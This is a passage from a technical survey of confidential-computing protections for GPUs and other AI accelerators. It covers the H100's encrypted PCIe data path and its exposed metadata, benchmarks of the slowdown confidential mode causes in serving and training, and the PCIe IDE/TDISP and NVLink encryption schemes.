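| HIX | Enclave on the CPU | CPU instructions, address translation and PCIe root complex | SGX, modified PCIe hardware and the GPU driver | Emulated CPU features with a real GPU; 26% on average |
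| HETEE | External controller | Controller and protected chassis | Controller, its operating system and the accelerator software | FPGA controller with four GPUs |
| ITX | Microcontroller beside the IPU | Microcontroller, trusted mode and encryption engines | Compiler; board components in the prototype | Manufactured chip; 3–58% in training |
| GuardAIn | NPU firmware | None | Nothing on the host | Existing NPU; 16% to under 0.1% in inference, excluding loading |

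The slowdowns cannot be used to rank the designs because they were measured on different workloads and on hardware of different ages. Each slowdown also depends heavily on how much arithmetic the accelerator does per byte it receives. HIX would have a much smaller slowdown on a large matrix multiplication than on pathfinding, and ITX would have a larger one if every job were as short as ResNet-20.

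A fixed schedule makes the host's behaviour easier to check. ITX and GuardAIn can compare a job with what its owner approved beforehand, and neither has to trust a program on the server to issue the right commands. A small command set would not be enough. Vaswani and colleagues argue that GuardNN, which has special instructions for secure inference, fails to guarantee integrity because a hostile CPU can change the order of those instructions.

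Predictable timing also helps protect against side channels. On the IPU, a memory access takes a fixed time, and the compiler can make the pattern of accesses independent of the data. Vaswani and colleagues conclude that the host can time a whole batch but not individual layers. The number of passes could still reveal the length of a language model's answer. GuardAIn leaves side channels out of scope.

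GPU programs can allocate memory and launch new work as they run, often in response to earlier results. Graviton supports this by checking each allocation and command as it arrives, so it needs an ownership table and slows short GPU programs the most. It also prevents the driver from moving a customer's data to close gaps, so free memory can become fragmented. Neither Graviton nor HIX supports on-demand paging, in which a GPU fetches data only when a program first uses it.

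Part of this burden comes from how people program GPUs rather than from the chips. PyTorch can send operations one at a time or assemble them into a graph first. Dhar and colleagues expect their method to work on GPUs that receive a complete graph, but have tested it only on the Ascend. They also criticize ITX for requiring a special compiler and preventing interactive work. Vaswani and colleagues say that ITX can serve a small, stable group of users as it is, but that a larger group would need a trusted front-end server to re-encrypt their requests.

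NVIDIA's H100 combines a GPU that blocks the host, as in Graviton, with a driver inside a TEE, as in HIX. Customers can keep using CUDA, but the TCB is larger than in ITX or GuardAIn.

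## How does a commercial GPU exchange data with a confidential virtual machine over PCIe?

The host can access the bounce buffer between an H100 and its CVM, so the safety of the data depends on keys that only those two hold. NVIDIA has published overviews of the scheme but keeps most of the firmware and the CUDA libraries closed. Gu and colleagues therefore reconstructed the scheme by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers, loading a modified OpenSSL library to intercept the closed software's encryption calls, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a CVM with 64 GB of memory.

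Three microcontrollers inside the GPU handle much of its security. The foundation processor starts first and checks the firmware that runs next. The system processor manages the GPU's resources and answers requests from the driver. The security processor, which NVIDIA calls SEC2, verifies signed commands and wipes memory. The copy engines have their own encryption hardware.

### Booting in confidential mode

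The untrusted host chooses whether the GPU runs in confidential-computing mode. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the host or the server's management controller writes the setting to a small permanent memory on the GPU and then resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware wipes the working memory and registers, sets up a firewall and only then opens the PCIe connection. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the attestation report records the setting, so a customer can detect this by checking the report before sending any data.

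The host could also select DevTools, a debugging mode in which the performance counters stay on. NVIDIA's descriptions of this mode conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on, while an NVIDIA blog post about the H100 says that the security protections are off. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, but it can accept work anyway. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 list as a known issue that the switch that lets the GPU accept work, normally off until after attestation, is already on in this mode. A customer who skipped attestation could therefore use the GPU without noticing that it was in DevTools mode.

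The boot sequence also has to stop the host from substituting its own firmware. Some boards carry an external controller that checks the foundation processor's firmware, and permanent boot code in the GPU checks it too. The driver in the CVM then places two pieces of firmware for the system processor, a loader and a resource manager, in unprotected host memory. The foundation processor copies the loader, verifies NVIDIA's signature on the copy and lets it run. The loader then copies the resource manager into GPU memory and verifies it there. Both are copied before they are checked because the host could otherwise change the firmware between the check and the copy.

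An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the security processor starts next, but Gu and colleagues could not observe that step. They also found that NVIDIA's public material attributes mode setup and attestation to the foundation processor in one place and to the security processor in another. They think this discrepancy doesn't affect security, since the customer has to trust both processors.

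### Forty-four keys from one secret

As the system processor starts, the driver opens a session with it using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating a device and agreeing on keys. Nertney describes the core of this setup as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side keeps a secret number, sends the other a public value calculated from it, and combines its own secret with the value it receives to get the same master secret. The host relays the messages and can read both public values, but it cannot calculate the master secret from them.

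The two ends derive 44 working keys from the master secret, and Gu and colleagues list them all:

- Six belong to the system processor. Two protect commands and replies, two protect small memory transfers, and two protect reports of memory faults.
- Six belong to the security processor. User programs, kernel drivers and the memory-wiping channel each have one key for encrypting data and one for signing commands.
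- Thirty-two belong to the copy engines. There are eight logical engines, and each has separate keys for the two directions of travel and for user and kernel software, so 8 × 2 × 2 = 32.

Separate keys stop the host from moving a message between paths. A genuine message to one copy engine fails the check at another, and so does a message that the host sends back to its sender. The security processor's keys all protect traffic towards the GPU. The processor can decrypt and verify messages but not encrypt them, so its replies are unprotected.

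### What the host can still see of the GPU

The firewall blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory and leaves a small part unprotected. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the GPU's compute units cannot read or write outside the protected region, so a faulty or malicious GPU program cannot copy the weights directly to host memory. The copy engines can access memory both inside and outside the region, but the hardware forces them to encrypt any data they move out of it.

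The firewall also hides most of the control registers, which the host accesses on an ordinary H100 through BAR0, a 16 MB window of addresses. To measure the difference, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, and ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
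| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that return a value falls from about 333,000 to 1,042. Hidden registers read as zero, so an attacker cannot tell them from addresses that have no register. The host needs some registers to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain them. Their program only read the registers, so it did not test whether the host can still change any of them.

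### Attestation and the ready switch

A Diffie-Hellman exchange does not by itself prove who is at the other end, so the CVM attests the GPU before using it. According to Nertney, the verifier sends the H100 a random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in its attestation report before signing it. The host therefore cannot present an old report from when the GPU was in a better state.

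The other precaution concerns the chain of five certificates that links the signature to NVIDIA. In the local verifier that Gu and colleagues studied, two of the certificates come from the GPU and three from the driver, including NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain.

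NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks reports. A customer without an internet connection can check them locally, but Nertney warns that the local list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

The driver accepts work only after a ready switch is turned on. The attestation software turns it on after a successful check, but users can also do so by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The switch guards against forgetting to attest, but a GPU in the ready state has not necessarily passed attestation.

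### Copying the weights to the GPU

Suppose the company from the earlier example now loads its 60 GB of weights. They start as plaintext in the CVM's private memory, and the software sends them in pieces. Each piece goes through the following steps:

1. The CUDA library in the CVM picks a channel, which is a command queue tied to one copy engine. It looks up that engine's host-to-device key and the channel's current counter value.
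2. It encrypts the piece with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key and the counter value. This produces ciphertext and a tag, which serves as the MAC.
3. It writes the ciphertext and the tag to the bounce buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches them across PCIe by DMA.
5. The engine calculates a tag of its own from the ciphertext, its copy of the key and its own counter value. If the two tags differ, the transfer fails with an error.
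6. If they match, the engine places the decrypted piece in the protected region. Both ends then advance their counters.

Results travel the other way under a different key.

Gu and colleagues observed only the CPU's side of this exchange, in which the CUDA library fetched the copy engines' keys from the kernel driver and passed them to OpenSSL. The account of the GPU's side comes from NVIDIA's descriptions.

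Most CUDA programs run unchanged because the library does this work for them, but some functions do not work through a bounce buffer. According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), a program can no longer register its own memory for the GPU to read directly, and network cards cannot exchange data directly with the GPU. The guide also lists the Multi-Process Service as unsupported. Han and Talbot used that service to attack a neighbour's matrix multiplication, so their set-up would not run in this mode.

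### Counters, replay and new keys

Suppose a channel has reached message 500, and the host puts a saved copy of message 312's ciphertext and tag back in the bounce buffer. The CVM computed that tag with counter value 312, but the copy engine now computes its own with 500, so the tags differ and the transfer fails. As in Graviton, the counter also exposes dropped and reordered messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur stress that the receiver uses its own counter value and ignores any sent with the message, so changing the sent value doesn't help the host.

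AES-GCM uses the counter value as a 96-bit initialization vector (IV). The key and IV together generate a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender XORs with the plaintext. If the sender used the same key and IV for two messages, both would have the same stream, and an attacker could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel it out and learn how the plaintexts differ. The counter therefore must not wrap round to zero. When its values run out, the two ends must agree on new keys or stop communicating.

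NVIDIA warns in its release notes that exhausting the IV counter will crash the application, because transfers "will fail to complete". The usable counter must therefore be much smaller than 96 bits, since a full 96-bit counter has about 8 × 10^28 values, enough for a billion messages a second over 2.5 trillion years. The likely reason is that all the channels on one copy engine share a key, as Gu and colleagues found, while each keeps its own count. Two channels would soon use the same IV unless part of it identified the channel, and those bits are not available for counting. The release notes do not give the number of bits that remain.

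The volume of data is another reason to change keys. By a standard bound, an attacker's chance of telling n encrypted 16-byte blocks from random data is no more than about n²/2^129. The 60 GB of weights make 3.75 billion blocks, so the chance is below 1 in 10^19. A thousand times as much data would make that bound a million times larger. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of its programming reference, correspondingly defines the threshold for replacing keys as a limit on the "attacker advantage".

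NVIDIA's support for key rotation was still incomplete in 2025. When confidential mode became generally available in 2024, NVIDIA listed rotation as missing, and customers had to shut down and relaunch the CVM to get new keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that the software replaces keys automatically, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list rotation as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in Protected PCIe, a mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one CVM. In those notes, NVIDIA links the exhaustion crash to Protected PCIe and recommends restarting the CVM where rotation is unavailable. A company serving a model around the clock should schedule a restart before the counters run out, because restarting requires repeating attestation and reloading the weights.

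### Wiping memory after use

A host can kill the CVM at any time, leaving the weights in the GPU's memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the GPU locks itself once the driver exits and stays locked until a reset. After the reset, the host cannot reach the GPU's memory or registers over PCIe until the firmware has wiped them, even if the host has turned off confidential mode for the next customer. The wipe also removes the session keys.

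An NVIDIA driver normally shuts the GPU down when no program is using it. In confidential mode, that would destroy the keys, and the GPU cannot start another SPDM session without a reset. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the driver loaded permanently.

The driver also wipes memory that a program frees while the CVM is still running. Gu and colleagues found that it divides a large block into smaller chunks, writes a command to overwrite each chunk with zeros, signs the commands and sends them to the security processor. The security processor verifies each signature, overwrites the memory and sets a completion signal in shared memory. The signatures stop the host from shrinking or redirecting a wipe.

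### Six paths across PCIe

Bulk copies are only part of the traffic. Gu and colleagues identified and examined six paths between the CVM and the GPU. In the table below, the middle column lists what they observed, and the right-hand column lists what they think an attacker could do with it. They do not report carrying out any of these attacks.

| Path | Observed exposure | Inferred risk |
|---|---|---|
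| Driver commands to the system processor | Queue pointers and message headers in plaintext | Tracking commands; reordering, repeating or omitting them |
| Small memory transfers through the system processor | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer | Guessing the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each fault is visible to the host | Noticing faults; low risk |
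| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically | The security processor's queue and completion signals are neither encrypted nor signed | Redirecting the queue, though signatures should block false commands |
| Memory wiping | Readable commands and unprotected completion signals | Watching wipes; forging the signal that one has finished |
| CUDA data and programs | Library fetches keys and calls encryption functions; the rest is closed | Unknown |

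The clearest leak is in the driver's commands to the system processor. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its header in plaintext, along with the pointers that show which message is next. The host first has to find these structures in the CVM's memory, which is easy. A table of 129 addresses gives the location of every part of the two queues, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore search memory in 4,096-byte pages for one that begins with its own address. This takes fewer than 17 million checks for a CVM with 64 GB of memory.

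The host can then follow each command as it happens. Gu and colleagues say that when a message takes up more than one slot in the queue, its length identifies the type of command with high accuracy, though they give no figure.

The host may also be able to disrupt the commands, but this is less certain. Gu and colleagues argue that it could reorder, repeat or drop commands by rewriting the pointers, which would partly undermine the job's integrity. However, the host cannot forge the encrypted content. If this queue has message counters like those on the copy engines, a repeated or misplaced command would fail its tag check, and the attack would only stop the job. Gu and colleagues describe such counters only for the copy engines, so someone would have to try the attack to find out whether it can do more.

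The timing leak concerns only small internal transfers by the driver, and the weights travel by another path. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 transfers between the driver and the system processor over the lifetime of a CVM (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, because the fixed overhead of making the request dominated. Those of 4,096 bytes formed a separate, slower group. A host that timed the requests could tell the two groups apart.

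Adapting older software, such as unified memory, to the new mode took a lot of work. The driver has to send commands, such as page table updates, to the copy engines, but the engines' queues are now in protected GPU memory, where the CPU cannot write. The driver first sends signed commands to the security processor, which sets up 16 launch channels inside the protected region, each with a partner channel that resets it after use. To run a task, the driver encrypts the task's commands and a short launch program and puts both in shared memory. A fixed routine in the launch channel decrypts the launch program, which then decrypts the commands and starts them on another copy engine.

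Almost everything on this route is either encrypted or inaccessible to the host, except the security processor's own queue, which has to work before the protected channels exist. A host could point this queue at its own commands, but they would lack a valid signature.

The unprotected completion signals for memory wiping look more serious, because a host could falsely report that a wipe has finished. The harm would probably stay within one customer's CVM, though, since the GPU wipes all its memory at the next reset before anyone else can use it.

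### The closed CUDA path

The example company's weights, its customers' prompts and the programs that process them all travel through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, which has little contact with the kernel drivers once a job is running. This path matters most to the company, but outsiders know the least about it. Gu and colleagues could see which keys the software used but not how it protects a program's arguments, launch settings or command queues, and they label their account of that protection as speculation. NVIDIA states that the system encrypts and signs all command buffers and GPU programs before they cross PCIe.

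There is some reason to want evidence for this beyond NVIDIA's own statements. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, and NVIDIA's blog post includes synchronization signals among the encrypted data. Neither statement is true of the security processor, whose commands cross the link unencrypted and whose completion signals have no protection. When presenting their work at a conference, Gu and colleagues concluded that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Their experiments don't contradict the claim that bulk data is secured, but for CUDA traffic that claim still depends partly on inference.

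None of the six investigations recovered a weight, a prompt or a key. From the confirmed leaks, a host can learn that the driver is sending commands, wiping memory or handling a fault, and roughly when. Most of the driver's commands probably come at the start and end of a job, because that is when CUDA communicates with the kernel driver, so they would reveal little about individual prompts.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Their paper records no response, but it notes that the driver later gained two keys reserved for wiping commands, which older versions signed with the same key as other kernel commands. One of the new keys signs the wiping commands, and the other could encrypt them, but the driver does not yet use it. Protecting the completion signals would be harder because the security processor has no way to encrypt a reply.

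The tests used driver versions 550 and 570 on an H100. Later versions may behave differently, but with version 590 both Hopper and Blackwell still sent all protected PCIe traffic through bounce buffers. Blackwell's hardware can encrypt the PCIe link itself and access a CVM's private memory directly, but only if the CPU, firmware and operating system also support this.

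## What does link protection cost, and what does encryption in hardware change?

Encrypting data in software for the bounce buffer slows a GPU server down. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, but they report the unfavorable results too.

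They ran each workload twice on a server with eight B200s, once in a TDX CVM with the GPU's confidential mode on and once in an ordinary virtual machine with it off. Both runs used the same disks, models and GPUs. Because the baseline was an ordinary virtual machine, the difference between the runs includes the overhead of the CVM itself. They rebooted the server between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a slow state. One early test without a reboot measured a 16 per cent performance loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2 per cent.

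Well-tuned serving software lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput in confidential mode. Unmodified software lost 30 to 40 per cent, and training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13 per cent longer. The GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed throughout, so nearly all of the loss came from communication.

### Copies and launches

Large copies between the confidential VM and one GPU ran at about 10 GB/s. A single CPU core encrypts the data for each GPU, at a rate of at most 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads, copies to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s.

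Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU, against 51.6 GB/s with protection off, and do not explain why the protected speed is so much lower than 10 GB/s. The example company's 60 GB of weights would take about 6 seconds to load at 10 GB/s and 17 at 3.5 GB/s, compared with just over a second on an unprotected server. The delay matters little if the model then stays in GPU memory for weeks, but a server that keeps part of its model in host memory would face such delays continually.

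The time taken to start work on the GPU matters more for a language model. Protection raised the time for each kernel submission, in which the CPU tells the GPU to run one small program, from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A model may need a couple of hundred submissions to produce each token.

To see how the delays add up, Asad and Grunseid wrote a minimal program that imitates a language model with 36 layers. Each layer needs five matrix multiplications and the output needs one more, for a total of 181 launches per step. A step took 2.64 milliseconds unprotected and 6.36 milliseconds protected, so confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds per launch, the 181 launches account for only 2.2 milliseconds of that increase.

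The paper does not explain the other 1.5. Each launch would have had to add about 20 microseconds to account for the whole delay. The paper gives 12 microseconds as a minimum and reports 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs in confidential mode, but the imitation model ran on one GPU.

The rule worked better on a real model. When vLLM, a popular serving program, served Qwen3.5-9B to eight users at once, each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer and throughput fell by a third. At 12 microseconds per launch, the added time equals about 190 launches, close to the roughly 185 that Asad and Grunseid give for vLLM.

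They attribute the 12 microseconds to the encrypted command channel to the GPU's system processor, which they traced through system calls. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that, on the H100, CUDA had little contact with the kernel driver once a job was running. The two teams used different GPUs and driver versions, so both may be right, but the size of the delay is better established than its cause.

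Whatever the cause, a program can avoid most of the delay by grouping its launches. A CUDA graph records a sequence of launches so that the CPU can submit them together. With the whole step in one graph, the imitation model slowed by only 4 per cent. Real serving software usually has to split the step into several graphs, so it saves less.

### Why unmodified software loses a third

After each step, a serving program copies the new tokens back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during this copy. In confidential mode the copy blocks the scheduler, so the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes.

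Asad and Grunseid saw this with SGLang, another serving program, running the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. With 64 requests in progress, throughput fell 39 per cent, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The GPU also used less power because it spent more time waiting.

The remedy is to move the copy to a separate thread. In one single-GPU test, this and related patches cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection. A patched server running a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 per cent at every load tested, though it lost 6.5 per cent with one combination of long prompts and long answers. Part of the improvement over the 39 per cent loss comes from using a larger model, which takes longer on each step, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total.

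Confidential mode can also slow serving software because it restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, which an attacker could use as a side channel. Some serving software uses these timers to choose the fastest of several versions of a GPU program, so in confidential mode it may choose a slow one. The patches switch the software to a different clock.

### Results on other GPUs

NVIDIA tested the same kind of patched software on its B300 and published the results in July 2026. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98 per cent of unprotected performance, but only two of its 14 measurements reached that level. The average loss was 4.9 per cent for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8 per cent for prompts of 8,192.

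The H100 results are worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a Google Cloud server with one H100 and tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report throughput drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divided the difference by the protected throughput. Dividing by the unprotected throughput, as is usual, gives drops of 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

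They also found that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token, but this adds little to the throughput result. In that test they sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, although the unprotected server could finish only about 1.5 per second in their other experiment. The average wait was 280 seconds, presumably nearly all of it in a queue, which grows longer when the server is slower.

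The other experiment, which held the number of requests in progress constant, is more useful for planning. Throughput on the protected Qwen server stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, when it reached 0.84 requests per second, while the unprotected server kept improving until 40 and reached 1.01. A company that sized its service from tests at low load could run out of capacity sooner than it expected.

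*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200, throughput fell by 62.8 per cent for a single request and 35.0 per cent for a batch of 64.

| Measurement | GPU and model | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s; MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Patched SGLang | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
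| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified | One B200; Qwen3-8B | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server; Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100; Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not named | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200; Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 35–63% |

A fixed delay per step would explain most of the spread in reported performance losses. Schambach and colleagues used a small model with 8-bit weights, which makes each step very short, and serving software from early 2025, before the patches. Their loss shrank as the batch grew, as expected when more requests share the same delay. The low figures come from large models on patched software.

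The H100 results are harder to explain because Wang, Waqas and Smith did not measure where the time went. The example company's model has about as many parameters as their Qwen model. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point. Patched software might well reduce the extra capacity needed, but none of these studies tested it on an H100.

### Paging memory between the CPU and GPU

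Unified memory lets a GPU program use more data than fits in the GPU's memory. When the program touches a page that is still in host memory, the GPU reports a fault, and the driver encrypts the page and sends it over. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, ISCA, June 2026) found that the driver encrypts these pages at only about 1.3 GB/s, so moving 60 GB takes about 46 seconds.

Paging is slow because the driver encrypts 4 KB at a time, on one thread, using the Linux kernel's cryptographic code. Ordinary copies use the OpenSSL library instead. On an H100 server, a newer version of OpenSSL raised their speed from 3.03 to 8.61 GB/s but did not speed up paging. A difference in OpenSSL versions could also explain the conflicting figures of 3.5 and 10 GB/s in the B200 paper, which does not name the version.

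The CPU also cannot encrypt a page until it knows the page's place in the sequence, because the encryption depends on the message counter. Yang and Jog found that the driver's thread spent 87 per cent of its time on average waiting for faults, but could not use that time to encrypt pages in advance.

Their proposal gives each 2 MB block of memory its own counter, so the CPU can encrypt blocks in any order while it waits. The GPU keeps its copy of the counters in its on-package memory, which the researchers assume an attacker cannot read or change.

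In a simulator that used timings from a real H100, the design ran 16 programs an average of 2.22 times as fast as the existing method. Hiding the encryption time completely would have raised that to 2.36 times. Faster encryption hardware without the new counters reached only 1.19 times, because the program still had to wait for each page. These programs move data constantly, so the results do not apply to a language model that fits in GPU memory.

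### How PCIe IDE and TDISP admit a device

Two parts of the PCIe standard are meant to replace the bounce buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a CVM establishes trust in a device and gives it access to private memory.

The host cannot be in charge of this, so the CPU side needs a trusted component called the TEE Security Manager. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 16/31] coco/tdx-host*, describes it as the agent that speaks TDISP to devices and manages private memory for the platform. For a GPU, the process goes as follows:

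1. **Authenticate the device.** The security manager opens an SPDM session with the GPU and obtains its certificates and measurements of its firmware.
2. **Encrypt the link.** The two ends use that session to set up encryption keys in the CPU's PCIe port and in the GPU. From then on the hardware encrypts the contents of each packet and protects it with a MAC and a counter.
3. **Lock the configuration.** The host still sets up the GPU, for example by choosing the addresses where its registers appear. The security manager then tells the GPU to lock these settings and report them. If someone changes a locked setting later, the GPU enters an error state and stops accepting the CVM's private traffic.
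4. **Admit the device to the CVM.** Software in the CVM checks the certificates, measurements and reported settings. If it accepts them, the security manager starts the protected connection.
5. **Allow direct DMA.** The GPU sets a marker called the T-bit on its packets to show that they belong to the trusted connection. The CPU checks the marker and the permitted addresses, then lets the GPU read or write the CVM's private memory. The CVM can use the GPU's registers over the same connection.

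The example company's weights would then go directly from the CVM's private memory to the GPU. The CPU's memory controller decrypts the weights as it reads them, the PCIe port encrypts them before sending them, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. Someone tapping the link could still see when packets pass and how large they are.

Intel, AMD and Arm supply the CPU's side of this process. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the security manager is the TDX Module, the firmware that already isolates CVMs. AMD's SEV-TIO uses the security processor built into AMD's CPUs, and Arm uses its Realm Management Monitor, which manages Arm's equivalent of CVMs. The GPU follows the same protocol in each case. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, says developers for AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V are building the common Linux code together.

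### What disappears, and what the customer has to trust

Encryption in hardware removes the bounce buffer, the software encryption and the extra copying. It should also remove the 10 GB/s limit, because that limit comes from one CPU core. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect it to be faster but give no figure. On Asad and Grunseid's server, the upper limit would be the unprotected speed of 51.6 GB/s. The effect on the 12-microsecond launch delay is harder to predict because the cause of the delay is uncertain.

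Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers between network cards and GPUs to work again once both devices support TDISP. That would help providers that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, which moves a lot of data between GPUs. Gu and colleagues found exposed queue pointers and completion signals. NVIDIA could move these into the CVM's private memory, though it may not have planned to.

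In exchange, the customer has to trust the GPU with more. With a bounce buffer, a malicious GPU can steal the weights it has received but cannot search the CVM's private memory. TDISP lets a device access that memory once the CVM has accepted it. Gu and colleagues point out that TDX Connect requires the device to be in the CVM's TCB. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose other customers' prompts waiting in the CVM, or the keys to the company's storage.

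The TCB also gains the encryption hardware in the CPU's PCIe port and the new code in the security manager. A PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must support IDE by passing encrypted packets through, but does not need the keys.

This hardware can have flaws. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned that an attacker with physical or low-level access to an IDE link might craft packets that make the receiver accept stale or corrupted data, which the counters and MACs should prevent. Manufacturers have to implement a correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard, and customers depend on them for firmware updates. The operating system may not detect the problem because the link hardware handles encryption at a lower level.

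### What was available by late 2026

NVIDIA announced the hardware for inline encryption well before customers could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as a future option for the B100 and B200. The B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026, with driver version 595, still used a bounce buffer. They wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was "not yet shipping on this stack". NVIDIA listed the same driver version for its B300 tests in July 2026 and still said that confidential mode reduces bandwidth between the CPU and GPU.

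Linux added support in stages. Version 6.19, from early 2026, could authenticate a device and encrypt its link, but could not yet carry out the whole process of admitting the device to a CVM. According to the kernel's notes on that code, it may already help protect against someone capturing plaintext PCIe traffic.

Kardashevskiy's plan for the common code has four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory, and attestation. The patches he posted for AMD in February 2026 belong to the second phase. Since attestation comes last, a kernel with only the first three might accept a GPU before the CVM has a standard way to check the GPU's certificates and firmware.

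Intel's code was less advanced. *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*, a patch series posted in March 2026, covered only the encrypted link. In June, a maintainer merged a first small piece of the host code, by Gao (2026), into a development branch. Developers were still discussing the series in July.

The standard Linux kernel therefore seems to have lacked the complete path in mid-2026. A cloud provider could have built it sooner with its own kernel and the vendors' unreleased code. Someone renting a confidential GPU in late 2026 should assume it uses a bounce buffer unless the provider can show otherwise.

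### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU also sends data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. PCIe IDE does not cover this link.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitches that route NVLink traffic between them. Bounce buffers still protect data moving between the CPU and the GPUs, but data moving between GPUs travels in plaintext. NVIDIA explains that it chose to trust the NVLink connections because Hopper would have to send the data through its copy engines to encrypt it, which would slow some workloads down.

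The NVSwitches handle plaintext, so they become part of the TCB, and attestation in this mode covers them as well as the GPUs. Assigning the whole group to one CVM keeps other customers off the links but does not stop someone with access to the wires. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data but notes that NVLink is proprietary and that monitoring equipment may be hard to obtain. That difficulty gives some protection against a curious technician, but a well-funded attacker might build the equipment, so a company with very valuable weights should treat these links as unencrypted.

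Blackwell GPUs have hardware for encrypting NVLink, but support came later. According to NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025, a Blackwell CVM could have only one GPU. A customer later reported eight B200s working with encrypted NVLink and driver version 590 in another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* VentureBeat describes the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as encrypting every bus in the rack.

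Asad and Grunseid measured a noticeable slowdown from encryption on four B200s, although NVIDIA's hardware was said on the forum to encrypt at or near full speed. Copies between GPUs lost 11 to 12 per cent of their bandwidth when the copy engines moved the data and 18 per cent when the compute units did. In an all-reduce, where every GPU contributes numbers and receives the total, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. That is a loss of 16 per cent by these figures, though the paper reports 10. Very small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

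How much link protection slows the service a customer sees depends on how the model is divided. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of every layer and combine their results with an all-reduce. The all-reduces are large while the model reads a prompt, because it handles many tokens at once, and small while it writes the answer, when they mostly overlap with other delays. MiniMax-M2.7 therefore lost 14.4 per cent of its throughput for 256-token answers and between 1 and 4 per cent for 2,048-token answers.

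Using fewer GPUs can reduce the loss. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3 per cent when eight GPUs shared each layer and 1.5 per cent when four did, and four GPUs still produced 94 per cent as many tokens as eight. For long prompts, it may be better not to split the attention layers, which relate the tokens to one another. The loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5 per cent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens when those layers were split over two GPUs. In a different model that did not split them, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent.

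Training exchanges data between GPUs at every step, and software changes cannot remove that traffic. A 41-billion-parameter model took 13 per cent longer per step with protection than without it (15.8 seconds against 13.95). A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, took 11 per cent longer. The range of 10 to 13 per cent excludes a third test, in which the 41-billion-parameter model trained with 8-bit numbers and slowed by 24 per cent. TDISP would not reduce any of these losses, because they arise on NVLink.

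## Why do some designs leave on-package memory unencrypted?

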